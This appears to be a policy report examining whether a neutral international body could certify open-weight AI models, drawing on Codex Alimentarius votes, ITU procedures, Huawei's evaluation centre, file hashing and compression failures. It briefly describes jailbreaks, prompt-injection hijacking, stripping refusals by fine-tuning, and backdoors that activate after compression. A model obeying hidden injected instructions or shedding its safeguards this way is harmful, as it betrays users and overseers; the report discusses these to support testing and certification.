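# Could a non-aligned multilateral body credibly certify the behavior of open AI models?

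## Open models, certificates, and why a third party is wanted

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In late 2026 the strongest open-weight models come mostly from Chinese companies, and people use them in many countries that build neither AI models nor the chips that run them. A ministry or bank in such a country must decide whether a model suits its purposes, and it may have reason to doubt both American and Chinese assurances. An international body outside the influence of both powers could, in principle, test the model against a written rule and sign a certificate that the model met it.

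### Weights and servers

The language models behind today's chatbots and software agents consist mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts billions or trillions of them until the model produces useful text, and afterwards they determine how it responds to any input. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, use "open-weight" only for models whose parameters the public can download and freely modify. They avoid "open source" because many developers who release weights withhold the training data or some of the code. Outsiders can then run the model but cannot rebuild it or trace what went into it.

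The company behind a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send it requests over the internet. The company can log a request, refuse it, change the model overnight or withdraw it. Users of an open model don't have to go through the developer. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) explains that they can run the model on machines of their choice, adapt it to new work and keep their data to themselves. The machines can be expensive, though. The leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has about 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At one byte per parameter, the file is about three terabytes, far more than a single AI chip can hold, so many users rent access from a hosting company instead.

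Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, because anyone who has the file can copy it and pass it on indefinitely. So no government can take the model away from a hospital that depends on it, and no developer can repair a dangerous fault in the copies already in circulation. Özcan and colleagues note that license terms do little to stop this spread, citing allegations that Meta's open models were used in China for military purposes that their license forbade. Users can also remove a model's built-in refusals with cheap further training. A certifier has the advantage that the file it tested in March will be the same in September, but if it later finds a serious defect, it can only withdraw its signature and warn people.

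### Where open models stand in December 2026

Moonshot AI, the Chinese startup behind Kimi, currently leads among open models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap with closed models by finding the day a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323 and trailed by 177 days. A Mozilla estimate, reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, is close to Raschka's figure for Kimi. These gaps cover only public models, and Raschka adds that the labs may have reached the same scores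 earlier in private.

A three-month lag matters little to most users. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic commercially successful. The pace of releases matters more to a certifier. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and the weights of its successor on November 4, so a six-month assessment of K3 would have ended after Moonshot had replaced it.

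Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organizations releasing powerful models openly, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Tencent, so China's strength does not rest on one company. They warn that use is hard to measure because people can run an open model anywhere and no central source records it. They could, however, count traffic on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads there and American developers for 15.8%. In September 2025, 63% of new derivatives (models made by modifying another) were based on a Chinese model.

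Newer figures also support this. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reported that in one week of June 2026 the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were all Chinese. By August, Fireworks, a single hosting company, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, which Cloutier and colleagues put at twice the volume of OpenAI's programming interface at the end of March. None of these figures shows which countries the users live in. Gordon writes that Chinese open models are popular in many developing countries for their balance of price and performance, but gives no figures. There is little evidence on the buyers who would most need a neutral certificate.

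### What a certificate consists of

For example, Moonshot's October launch post for Kimi K3.1 Pro described how the company had measured, and deliberately reduced, the model's ability to write working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called this unusually frank for a launch, but noted that nobody outside the company could check its numbers until the weights were released. A government might want to know whether the reduction worked before it lets its agencies install the model. Certifying this would take five steps.

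1. Requirement. Somebody writes down the rule, including its pass mark: for instance, that the model must fail to produce a working exploit in at least 95 of 100 listed cases.
2. Identified object. The certifier records exactly which file it is examining, since another version under the same name may behave differently.
3. Assessment. Testers run the model under stated conditions and examine whatever else the rule calls for, such as the developer's records.
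4. Decision. Somebody other than the testers compares the results with the pass mark and grants or refuses the certificate.
5. Follow-up. The certifier watches for new evidence, retests when it has to, and withdraws the certificate if the model turns out not to meet the rule.

A failure at any one step can make the result useless to the buyer. The tests may be excellent but run on the wrong file, or the decision may be fair but follow a rule so weak that every model passes.

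It also matters who assesses the model. Moonshot's statement about exploits is a developer's claim about its own model, which standards bodies call first-party assessment. The developer knows the model best but also has the most to gain from a good result. Meinhardt and colleagues report that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main AI testing office, found that many leading models performed differently under independent verification than in their developers' published results. The size of the difference varied.

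A buyer's check, or second-party assessment, has better incentives, because a bank that tests a model on its own loan files bears the loss if its assessment is wrong. But the bank needs skilled staff and a lot of hardware, and the next bank has to pay for the same work again. A third party with no stake in selling or using the model can test it once for everyone. Avoiding repeated testing is the usual economic argument for certification, and the saving is largest for countries with few testers of their own.

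Third parties in this formal sense already exist. CAISI, for example, has published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it neither makes nor sells. But CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and the US government's AI strategy is to "drive adoption of American AI systems" and standards throughout the world (quoted in Kerry, 2026, *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*). Its findings about a Chinese model may be correct, but a buyer in Jakarta would still want to get them from another source, and the events of June 2026 gave that buyer another reason to want one.

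### The June 2026 access order

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model: Fable 5 for general use and the less restricted Mythos 5 for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Within days, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's protections. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the finding to the Treasury secretary, and a scramble of about 24 hours followed. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a license to provide either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world.

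The US government's letter ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models but gave no specifics of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everybody. Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only minor flaws. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, an open Chinese model. This claim comes from a company that wanted its product back on sale. If the claim is right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could already get by downloading an open model.

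The legal basis was also uncertain. The government relied on export control law, and Rasser notes that it is unsettled whether that law applies to a foreigner who only sends requests to a model on American servers. Rasser's larger complaint is that the United States had no trusted, standardized process for evaluating such security claims, so the outcome depended on one company's word against another's.

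Foreign politicians reacted mainly to the loss of access. A British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5, and a former French prime minister compared AI to electricity that somebody else could unplug. Nolan (2026) collected these and similar responses in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Diplomats told Reuters that the following week, leaders of the G7, a group of large, rich democracies, discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban (*G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). Other countries would probably have to wait for access.

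The Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations on June 26. It lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and general access to Fable 5 returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter against the jailbreak and promised to give federal authorities early access to future frontier models. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. That offers little reassurance to foreign customers, whose interests may differ from those of the US.

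Chinese companies and officials saw an opportunity. Within days of the order, Z.ai released a new open model, GLM-5.2, and posted that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people". Its shares rose by more than 30% on the Monday. Price also helped their case. Gordon compares $3.48 per million output tokens for DeepSeek's V4 Pro with $50 for Fable 5. At a press conference on June 17, Foreign Minister Wang Yi invited all countries to join a planned World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement a month later. At the same press conference, Zhou Haibing, a senior economic planning official, said that China rejected closed and exclusive ways of developing technology (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*).

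The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) overstates all this by making it sound like a formal offer. The white paper Wang presented, as published by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, proposes training programs and the new organization but doesn't promise anyone a model. The free models came from companies that had been releasing them for years. Meinhardt and colleagues saw no guarantee that Beijing would keep supporting the practice. If the policy changed, users would keep the weights they had already downloaded, but companies might not release new ones.

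### A certifier that neither power controls

Most of the politicians who spoke up in June wanted their own models and data centers and did not ask for certificates. The case for a certifier depends on what happens to the many countries that cannot build such models and data centers. Nolan cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Kerry counts some 46 governments funding some 135 "sovereign AI" projects, but *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) found that most commercial products sold under that label are built on foreign technology. Countries that cannot build their own models will go on running other people's. Downloading the weights protects them from a sudden cutoff, but they cannot inspect the training that produced the several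 trillion numbers in the file.

For such a buyer, a non-aligned body is an intergovernmental organization that neither the United States nor China can direct, defund or shut down. Both powers may belong to it, as long as neither can sway its findings. Such a body need not be linked to the Non-Aligned Movement, the group of states that stayed out of the Cold War blocs, and membership of that movement would not prove a certifier independent.

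A certificate is credible if it gives a buyer who trusts neither power good reason to believe it. This takes good tests as well as independence, since a neutral organization with poor tests deserves no more belief than a partisan one with good tests. Good tests and independence are hard to combine because the computing power needed for serious testing is overwhelmingly in the two countries whose influence the certifier has to escape. The question is whether any international body could stay out of their control and still carry out all five steps well enough to be worth believing.

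## Who writes the requirement: lessons from Codex Alimentarius and the ITU

A certifier can't test a model until someone has written the requirement the model must meet, and people agree on little of what it should contain. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that developers had no common standard for when to release an advanced model openly, so one company could publish a model that another would have held back as too dangerous. People who want a treaty on dangerous AI also disagree. Many of their proposals would require oversight of any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found proposed thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, so the strictest is 10,000 times lower than the loosest.

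Governments have argued over food and telecommunications standards in much the same way for decades. Their record gives some idea of which rules an international body can and can't settle.

### Which behaviors to certify

A buyer might want a certificate for any of the behaviors below. "Hijacking" means that a model reads instructions that somebody hid in a web page or email and obeys them instead of its user.

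| Behavior | What testers can count | What people would still dispute | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of generated code | Known types of flaw in programs the model writes | Which flaws are serious enough to count | Mostly technical |
| Resistance to hijacking | Hidden instructions that the model follows | How much usefulness to give up for safety | Mostly technical |
| Accuracy across languages | Wrong answers to the same questions in each language | Which languages to include; contested facts such as borders | Mostly technical |
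| Refusal of dangerous requests | Listed requests that the model refuses | Which requests are dangerous | Mixed |
| Slant on political questions | Changes in the answer when the wording or language changes | What a neutral answer would be | Mostly values |

Governments agree on some of the requests a model should refuse, but not all. Almost all would want it to refuse to give instructions for making nerve gas, but they would disagree about whether it should help organize an unauthorized protest. Agreeing on a requirement for political slant would be harder still, since no answer about the status of Taiwan would satisfy Beijing, Taipei and Washington. Testers can show that a model answers differently in Chinese and in English, but they can't tell from that which answer is slanted.

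Even a technical measurement doesn't determine the pass mark. Two engineers may agree that 8% of the programs a model writes would expose a database to attackers, and still disagree about whether a hospital should accept that rate. The answer depends on what the hospital would use instead and how much risk it will tolerate.

### How Codex makes a food standard

The Codex Alimentarius Commission sets international food standards under two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO). Its handling of ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner, illustrates how it sets them.

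FAO and WHO first convene independent experts, the Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives, to assess whether traces of a veterinary drug in meat could harm the people who eat it. The committee then recommends maximum residue limits, the highest concentrations of the drug that meat may contain. According to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012), the limits for ractopamine, a growth promoter, are 10 micrograms per kilogram in muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney.

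Governments then decide whether to adopt the limits. A draft goes through eight steps, including rounds of comment, and at Step 8 the full Commission adopts it, sends it back or holds it. The rules, which FAO publishes, separate the scientists' assessment of harm from the governments' decision about what to allow. Governments may consider factors other than science, but only those that countries can accept worldwide. European consumers' dislike of drugged meat is hard to fit under that rule because consumers elsewhere don't share it.

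Codex standards are voluntary, but trade law gives them force. Under the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, a country whose food rules conform to Codex standards is presumed to comply with the treaty. A country may set stricter rules if it can justify them scientifically and bases them on a risk assessment. If it has no risk assessment, exporters' governments can bring a case against it and may win permission to retaliate with tariffs.

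This agreement covers food, animals and plants, so it wouldn't apply to AI models. A separate WTO agreement covers technical standards for products in general. In a dispute about what Europe could label as sardines, the WTO's Appellate Body decided that a Codex standard counted under that second agreement, and that a standard could count even if it was adopted without consensus (InforMEA, a UN legal database, has a summary). It is unsettled whether a downloadable model is a product under that agreement. If it is, an AI requirement that passed by one vote could have legal consequences for the countries that voted against it.

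### The votes on hormones and growth promoters

In 1995 the Codex Alimentarius Commission considered limits for five growth hormones used in cattle. The United States and other beef exporters wanted to adopt the limits at once. Europe had banned hormone-treated meat, and Spain, speaking for the EU, moved to adjourn the debate. Supporters of the motion wanted to wait for a scientific conference later that year. The Commission's report of the session lists 28 members in favor of adjourning, including the EU countries, India, Russia, Norway and Switzerland, and 31 against, including the United States, Canada, Australia, Brazil, Japan and China. Five abstained.

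The United States then asked for a secret ballot, and the limits passed by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. The European Community's observer complained that secrecy contradicted Codex's promise of more transparency, and that the result cast doubt on the value of its work. At the same session the members voted 33 to 31 to postpone a decision on bovine somatotropin (rBST), a hormone that raises milk yields. A few delegations could therefore decide whether either product had an international standard. Britain, Kenya and Iraq had supported delay on the beef hormones but opposed it on the milk hormone, while South Korea and Hungary did the reverse.

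The United States took the European ban to the WTO in 1996. A panel ruled against Europe the next year, partly because the ban was not based on the international standards. The Appellate Body softened that part of the ruling in 1998. *EC – Hormones*, a WTO case summary, explains that a country can base its rules on a Codex standard without conforming to it. Europe still lost because its ban did not rest on a risk assessment. In July 1999 the United States began retaliating against European goods, at a level of $116.8 million a year according to the European Commission's *WT/DS48*. The EU commissioned more studies and kept the ban, which was still in place in January 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute*.

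The vote therefore failed to produce a common rule, though it gave the exporters a legal argument. Europe could hold out because it had a large market and its own scientists. A small country that wanted stricter rules than Codex would have had to pay for a risk assessment that could survive a legal challenge.

Ractopamine came to a vote in 2012, after its limits had been stuck at Step 8 for two years. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) records that Ghana asked for the vote and that this time the EU asked for secrecy. Members agreed to a secret ballot by 92 to 41 and to proceed to a decision by 68 to 64. They then adopted the limits by 69 to 67, with seven abstentions, so the vote would have been tied if one member had switched sides.

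The Cattle Site's *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Residue Levels for Beef* (2012) lists the United States, Brazil, Costa Rica, Ghana and the Philippines as supporters, along with most of the world outside Europe. That last claim can't be right, because the Council of the European Union's *Ractopamine* (2012) names China, India, Russia and many African and Asian countries among those strongly opposed. Opposition that broad also fits a two-vote margin much better.

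The two sides disagreed about whether the dispute was scientific. The American delegates thought that the scientific issues were settled, apart from a limit for lung tissue, and that the opposition was mostly about consumer concerns. The EU replied that its own food safety agency had questioned the data and method behind the experts' intake calculation. The EU also opposed using drugs to make animals grow faster, regardless of residue levels. An AI certifier should expect similar disputes, because a government that dislikes a model's answers about its history has good reason to describe its objection as a flaw in the test.

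In October the EU's ministers confirmed that they would keep their ban on ractopamine, and declared that slim majorities undermined the "credibility and universal acceptance" of Codex standards (Council of the European Union (2012)). Taiwan's government relied on the Codex vote despite its slim majority. *Opposition urged to change stance on US beef imports* (Shih (2012)) reported that the government's spokesman cited the vote to press opposition parties, which had asked to wait for the Codex decision, to admit American beef with traces of the drug.

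### Does Codex mostly work by consensus?

Defenders of Codex can fairly call these votes exceptions. At the 2012 session the Commission also adopted more than 270 limits for 19 pesticides and over 150 provisions on food additives, and the American report mentions no votes on them. Even the United States, which had just won, called for voting to remain a rare exception. Under rules in place since 1999, members should vote only after efforts to reach consensus have failed. In 2023 the Commission voted on another growth promoter, zilpaterol, and adopted every other text on its agenda, according to Leprêtre (2024).

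The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Concept of "Consensus" and Its Application Within Codex* (2008) describes a milk hygiene code that took more than 12 years to develop because developing countries feared it would ignore the limits on what small dairy farmers could do. The solution, a separate text for small farms, came out of informal meetings. In another case, two countries blocked a code of practice over the definition of "antimicrobial" until the chair got them to settle it outside the meeting. Arguments about what counts as a successful hijacking, or about tests that suit English better than Swahili, could probably be settled the same way.

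Consensus works much less well when countries disagree about whether to allow something at all. Codex members returned to rBST in 1997 and suspended the debate again. By 2015 experts had assessed the hormone three times, but DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015) reports that members again left it at Step 8. Legal force seems to make this worse. When the Codex Secretariat asked committee chairs about reaching consensus, the limitations they raised included WTO recognition, which sometimes left members in opposed positions that nobody would abandon.

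An outside evaluation in 2002 suggested requiring a two-thirds majority when consensus fails. The members never agreed to it. It would have changed the result in each of these cases:

| Year | Subject | For | Against | Abstained | Share of votes in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Growth hormones | 33 | 29 | 7 | 53% |
| 1997 | Natural mineral water | 33 | 31 | 10 | 52% |
| 2012 | Ractopamine | 69 | 67 | 7 | 51% |
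| 2023 | Zilpaterol | 88 | 49 | 11 | 64% |

Of the four, zilpaterol had the best case for a comfortable majority, and it would still have fallen four votes short. Russia, which voted against, deeply regretted the lack of consensus, and China called the outcome the second "failure of Codex" it had witnessed (quoted in Food Safety News, *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter*, 2023). A higher threshold would have spared Codex these complaints but left it with no international limit for the drug.

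China voted with the United States in the 1995 roll call but joined the EU in opposing it in 2012 and 2023. The members of an AI standards body wouldn't necessarily split into American and Chinese blocs on every question either, which is mildly encouraging for a non-aligned certifier.

The Codex Commission put zilpaterol on the list for expert assessment in 2012 and did not adopt limits for it until 2023. Kimi K3, by comparison, had a successor after about four months. An AI body that negotiated a separate limit for each model would never catch up, so it would need rules that apply to any model and a way for experts to update the tests without going back to a full assembly of states.

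### The ITU and its company delegates

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, gives companies a much larger part in writing its standards, which it calls Recommendations. Companies join as "sector members", and their staff can submit proposals, draft text and chair working groups, but governments have the final say. A draft with consequences for policy or regulation goes to the member states for consultation, and one objecting government can block it at the meeting that follows. A technical draft can pass within weeks if nobody raises a serious objection in a last round of comments. Recommendations are voluntary unless a country writes them into its laws.

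The shorter route makes it important to judge correctly which drafts are merely technical. Around 2019, Chinese companies including ZTE and Dahua proposed ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. Human rights groups objected that the drafts described how to use the technology as well as how to connect the equipment, and that few privacy experts were present when engineers discussed them. Countries without their own standards offices often adopt ITU texts as policy, so a description of use can become a national rule.

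Huawei's "New IP" proposal met more resistance. Huawei and its Chinese partners wanted the ITU to work on redesigning the internet's basic protocols, which they said future applications would require. Western governments and many internet engineers objected that the design would make it easier for states to control traffic, and that the work belonged with the engineering bodies that already maintain the protocols. The ITU did not take up the proposal. Both disputes were over technical specifications, but the underlying disagreement was about how much governments should be able to watch or control.

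*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) repeats a criticism that the ITU's procedures are not rigorous enough to keep out poor or politically motivated proposals, and that several important participants, including major US companies, have left as a result. Fort expects more from the private standards organizations discussed below. But the ITU has a procedure that comes closer to certification than anything at Codex.

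The ITU's radio arm published minimum requirements before any 5G network could carry the ITU's label, such as a peak download speed of 20 gigabits per second, and instructions for checking whether a technology met them. Any organization could then propose a technology. Proposers submitted their own assessments, and independent groups from several countries checked the candidates against the same requirements, mostly by calculation and computer simulation. Governments approved the final list of technologies in 2021.

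India's telecom standards society submitted a technology called 5Gi to the ITU, a variant of mainstream 5G meant to extend rural coverage. It met the requirements, and the ITU listed it beside the technology from 3GPP, the industry partnership behind most of the world's mobile networks. A country outside the leading group of manufacturers could therefore get a fair assessment from a UN body. But the listing brought India little business. 3GPP later absorbed the main features of 5Gi, which never became a separate product with its own market. Unlike a medicine that has passed WHO prequalification, a radio technology on the ITU's list has no large international purchaser.

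The ITU fixed the requirements before it judged the candidates, and several groups evaluated each candidate with a common method. Both practices would transfer well to AI. The groups were less independent than their name suggests, because some included equipment makers with an interest in the result. It also helped that everybody wanted a faster and more reliable network. The same procedure could work for insecure code, where everybody wants fewer flaws, but would be harder to apply to refusals, because users disagree about how often a model should refuse.

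### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

A company can already get an AI certificate based on an international standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private bodies whose members represent countries and have equal votes. In August 2024, their joint committee on AI had 39 participating members, including Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia, and had published 31 standards. The best known standard for certification is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023.

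ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard that requires an organization to have an AI policy, give named people responsibility, assess the risks of its systems, keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An outside auditor checks that the organization does this and certifies the organization. The standard contains no test questions for models and no limit on how many insecure programs a model may write. A developer could pass the audit and then release a model that writes exploits on request, as long as the developer had assessed the risk and followed its own procedure for accepting it.

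This is still worth something to a customer of a closed model, because the certified company keeps running the service. It is worth less with an open model, because the weights go to thousands of users whom the auditor has never visited, and any of them can change the model. A ministry that downloads the weights benefits from the developer's incident-handling procedures only if the developer chooses to help.

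ISO and IEC could also write standards for testing models, and Fort notes that some exist but that more work is needed. She warns that the process is slow, that the organizations typically revise a standard only every five years, and that most committee members lack deep knowledge of AI, so companies could gain too much influence over them. Most of the standards are also behind a paywall, which is a problem if distrustful buyers are supposed to be able to read the requirement.

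### Publishing measurements and leaving pass marks to states

The international body could avoid many of these fights by publishing measurements and letting each state choose its own pass mark. Suppose it reports that a model produced working exploits in 12 of 100 listed cases. One country may accept up to 20 and another no more than 5. From a single test, the certifier can certify that the model meets the first country's requirement and refuse to certify it for the second.

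In food law, the WTO agreement already encourages common standards "without requiring Members to change their appropriate level of protection". But the Codex Commission also adopts limits, and its members fought over these in 1995 and 2012. If it had published the experts' assessment of ractopamine without adopting a limit, there would have been no majority to win. The EU would still have disputed the intake calculation, but scientists could have examined that calculation, giving the EU a better recourse than complaining after a lost vote.

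Fort partly supports this division. She thinks safety thresholds depend on a group's values and appetite for risk, and are best set by a small group of like-minded countries, meaning the United States and its allies. She recommends globally inclusive bodies for terminology and technical compatibility. But she also leaves shared testing methods to the like-minded countries, because they all value safety and civil liberties and would agree more easily. A buyer who distrusts the United States would probably not accept a test designed only by that country and its allies, so a non-aligned certifier would have to reject this part of her advice and seek agreement on methods among a wider group.

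States could still fight over what to measure. In 2012 the EU and others tried to keep the drug zilpaterol off the list for expert assessment, arguing that they would block the resulting standard anyway. FAO's lawyer advised that drugs meeting the usual criteria had always gone on the list, and the Codex Commission followed that practice. A certifier would need a similar written rule before its first case. Otherwise a government that expects an embarrassing result for its national champion could try to prevent the measurement, which would be worse than a dispute about the pass mark.

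Published numbers are also easy to misread. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may not be dangerous, because answering questions about biology falls far short of helping a novice build a weapon. They also quote the UK's AI Security Institute, which wrote in 2024 that evaluations could not yet give confident assurance that a system is "safe". A certificate would therefore have to make a much narrower claim, stating the behavior, the test conditions and the result, and never use the word "safe" on its own. Some treaty advocates want developers to prove that a model is safe before release, while Righetti assumes that governments will have to prove danger. Each state would also decide for itself who bears the burden of proof.

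Separating the measurement from the pass mark looks workable for insecure code, hijacking and accuracy across languages. It would also help with refusals if the certifier reported results for each type of request, so that a country could ignore the types it doesn't consider dangerous. Political slant doesn't fit into a single score, so the most a certifier could credibly do is publish the questions, the answers in several languages and the differences between them, and let readers judge.

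The countries with the fewest experts would get the least from a table of results, since they would have trouble choosing a pass mark and would probably copy one from the EU, the United States or China. That would bring back some of the influence that the certifier was supposed to keep out. Groups of countries with similar needs could instead set shared pass marks, perhaps through a regional organization. The certifier could also publish several worked examples for different uses, since a hospital and a tourist office need different pass marks even in the same country.

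## What exactly the certificate covers: weights, modified copies and hosted services

Once a ministry has chosen its pass mark, it has to make sure that the model it runs is the one the certifier tested. The name is little help because people post compressed, retrained and repackaged copies of popular models under nearly identical names, and a hosting company can give its service any name it likes.

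### Identifying the file

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from the entire contents of a file. SHA-256, the most common method, gives a 64-character code for a file of any size. If even one of a model's trillions of numbers changes, the code is completely different, and there is no publicly known way to make a second file with the same code. The certifier prints the hash in the signed certificate. A ministry can then download the model from any website or receive it on a disk, calculate the hash itself and check that it matches the certificate, so it doesn't have to trust the website or the courier. Calculating the hash of a three-terabyte model might take an hour.

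A large model comes as dozens of files, so the certificate needs a list of hashes. The list should include the small files as well as the weights, above all the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested files from the library of Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machine. Twelve versions of a small coding model, deepseek-coder-1.3B, did badly even without compression. All twelve lacked a label specifying how to split text, so the software used a generic rule and read 6 to 8% of the tokens differently. Patodiya does not blame the missing label outright, because some other models without it worked.

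A hash can also be too strict, because adding a comment to a file changes its hash but not the model's answers. Patodiya avoided this problem by comparing the blocks of numbers inside two files and ignoring the blocks' labels and order. A certifier could publish hashes for these blocks too, which would let users recognize a repackaged copy.

A file hash does not cover several of the operator's choices, including the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), the tools the model may use, and the software that runs it. A model that resists hijacking in a laboratory may fail once somebody connects it to a ministry's email. The certificate therefore has to list the settings used in the tests, so that a buyer can copy them or know that its own service differs.

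### Britain's Huawei evaluation center

Britain spent a decade trying to confirm that its telephone networks were running the same software its experts had examined. In November 2010 the Chinese manufacturer Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned the center, but its staff, about 40 in later years, needed British security clearances. They examined the source code of Huawei products used in Britain. Network equipment runs binaries, which are machine-readable files built from source code, so the evaluators had to show that the code they examined produced the binaries running on British networks. They called this match binary equivalence.

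Their first attempt, in 2011, failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the code. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and seems to have provided it from 2017, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020), the committee that supervised the center. Even then, the evaluators could not reliably repeat the builds. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) had blamed Huawei's build machines, which contained leftovers from earlier jobs, and its tools, some of which could turn the same code into different binaries. One broadband product got a repeatable build, but no British operator could install that version. After eight years, the board still could not be confident that the evaluators had read the code running in British networks.

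By the end of 2019 the center had matched eight product builds, but the board complained that each match was still a "bespoke project" rather than a product of Huawei's normal process. The four British operators were also running five versions of one 5G base station, which multiplied the work. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* was more positive. It reported that Huawei had met expectations for eight builds in 2020 and had promised to do so for every network product sold in Britain from that December.

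By then American sanctions had affected the center. The United States put Huawei's British subsidiary on a trade blacklist in 2019, and because HCSEC was part of that subsidiary, some of its testing equipment arrived late or not at all. The center had to move to a new company in November 2020 to keep working. Tighter American rules that year also made British officials doubt they could vouch for some future products, and they advised operators to stop buying them. In October 2022 the government ordered the removal of Huawei equipment, with the last deadlines at the end of 2025 and 2027, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Huawei* (2024). City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reported that no annual report had appeared since 2021. The government has since ended the board, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters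 Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

A certifier of open-weight models has an easier job because it tests the same file that users download. But the board's 2019 report also warned that a match between source and binary "in no way confers an assurance on either engineering quality or security". The center reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018. Likewise, a matching hash shows only that the certifier's results, good or bad, apply to the ministry's copy.

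### Compressed copies

Quantization, the usual way to compress a model, rounds each weight so that it takes up fewer bits, typically between 2 and 8 instead of 16. A 4-bit copy needs about a quarter of the memory of the 16-bit original, which makes it cheaper to run, but it has a different hash and may behave differently.

In August 2026 Patodiya tested all 305 eligible files from 15 families of models in Ollama's official library. Each file got 15 programming tasks, and any file that did far worse than less compressed versions of the same model got a full set of 164. Seven files, or 2.3%, solved at most six of the 164 tasks, and six of those files solved none. The failing files produced text at normal speed without crashing or refusing, so a user might have needed a while to notice that the answers were worthless.

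Patodiya then rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights, following the compression recipe indicated by their labels. All five matched the rebuilt versions exactly, block by block. This check, much the same one that the evaluators in Banbury struggled to carry out, ruled out tampering and damage, so the recipe itself had ruined the models. With Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small Chinese coding model, a better recipe that used sample text to decide which rounding errors mattered most raised the score at three compression levels from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks. Yet an even smaller model from the same family still worked after compression with the original recipe. A certifier therefore can't approve a recipe once and assume that it is harmless for every model.

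The failures all occurred among 48 heavily compressed files of models with at most 4 billion parameters, and none occurred among the other 257 files, so a moderately compressed copy of a large model is probably much safer. But Patodiya measured programming ability, and a copy that still writes good code could have lost some of its refusals. The 15-task check takes about 30 seconds per file and is good at finding wrecked models, but it would not detect a rise in dangerous answers from 2% to 8%. An attacker can also give a model a backdoor that produces malicious behavior only after compression.

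### Fine-tuning and the removal of protections

Fine-tuning is harder to deal with because its purpose is to change the model. A company might fine-tune a general model on tax law only to make it answer taxpayers better. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which such users weakened a model's protections by accident, and standard tests often missed the damage. In an early experiment, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on an ordinary collection of harmless instructions. Its rate of harmful answers to dangerous requests rose from under 1% to about 16%.

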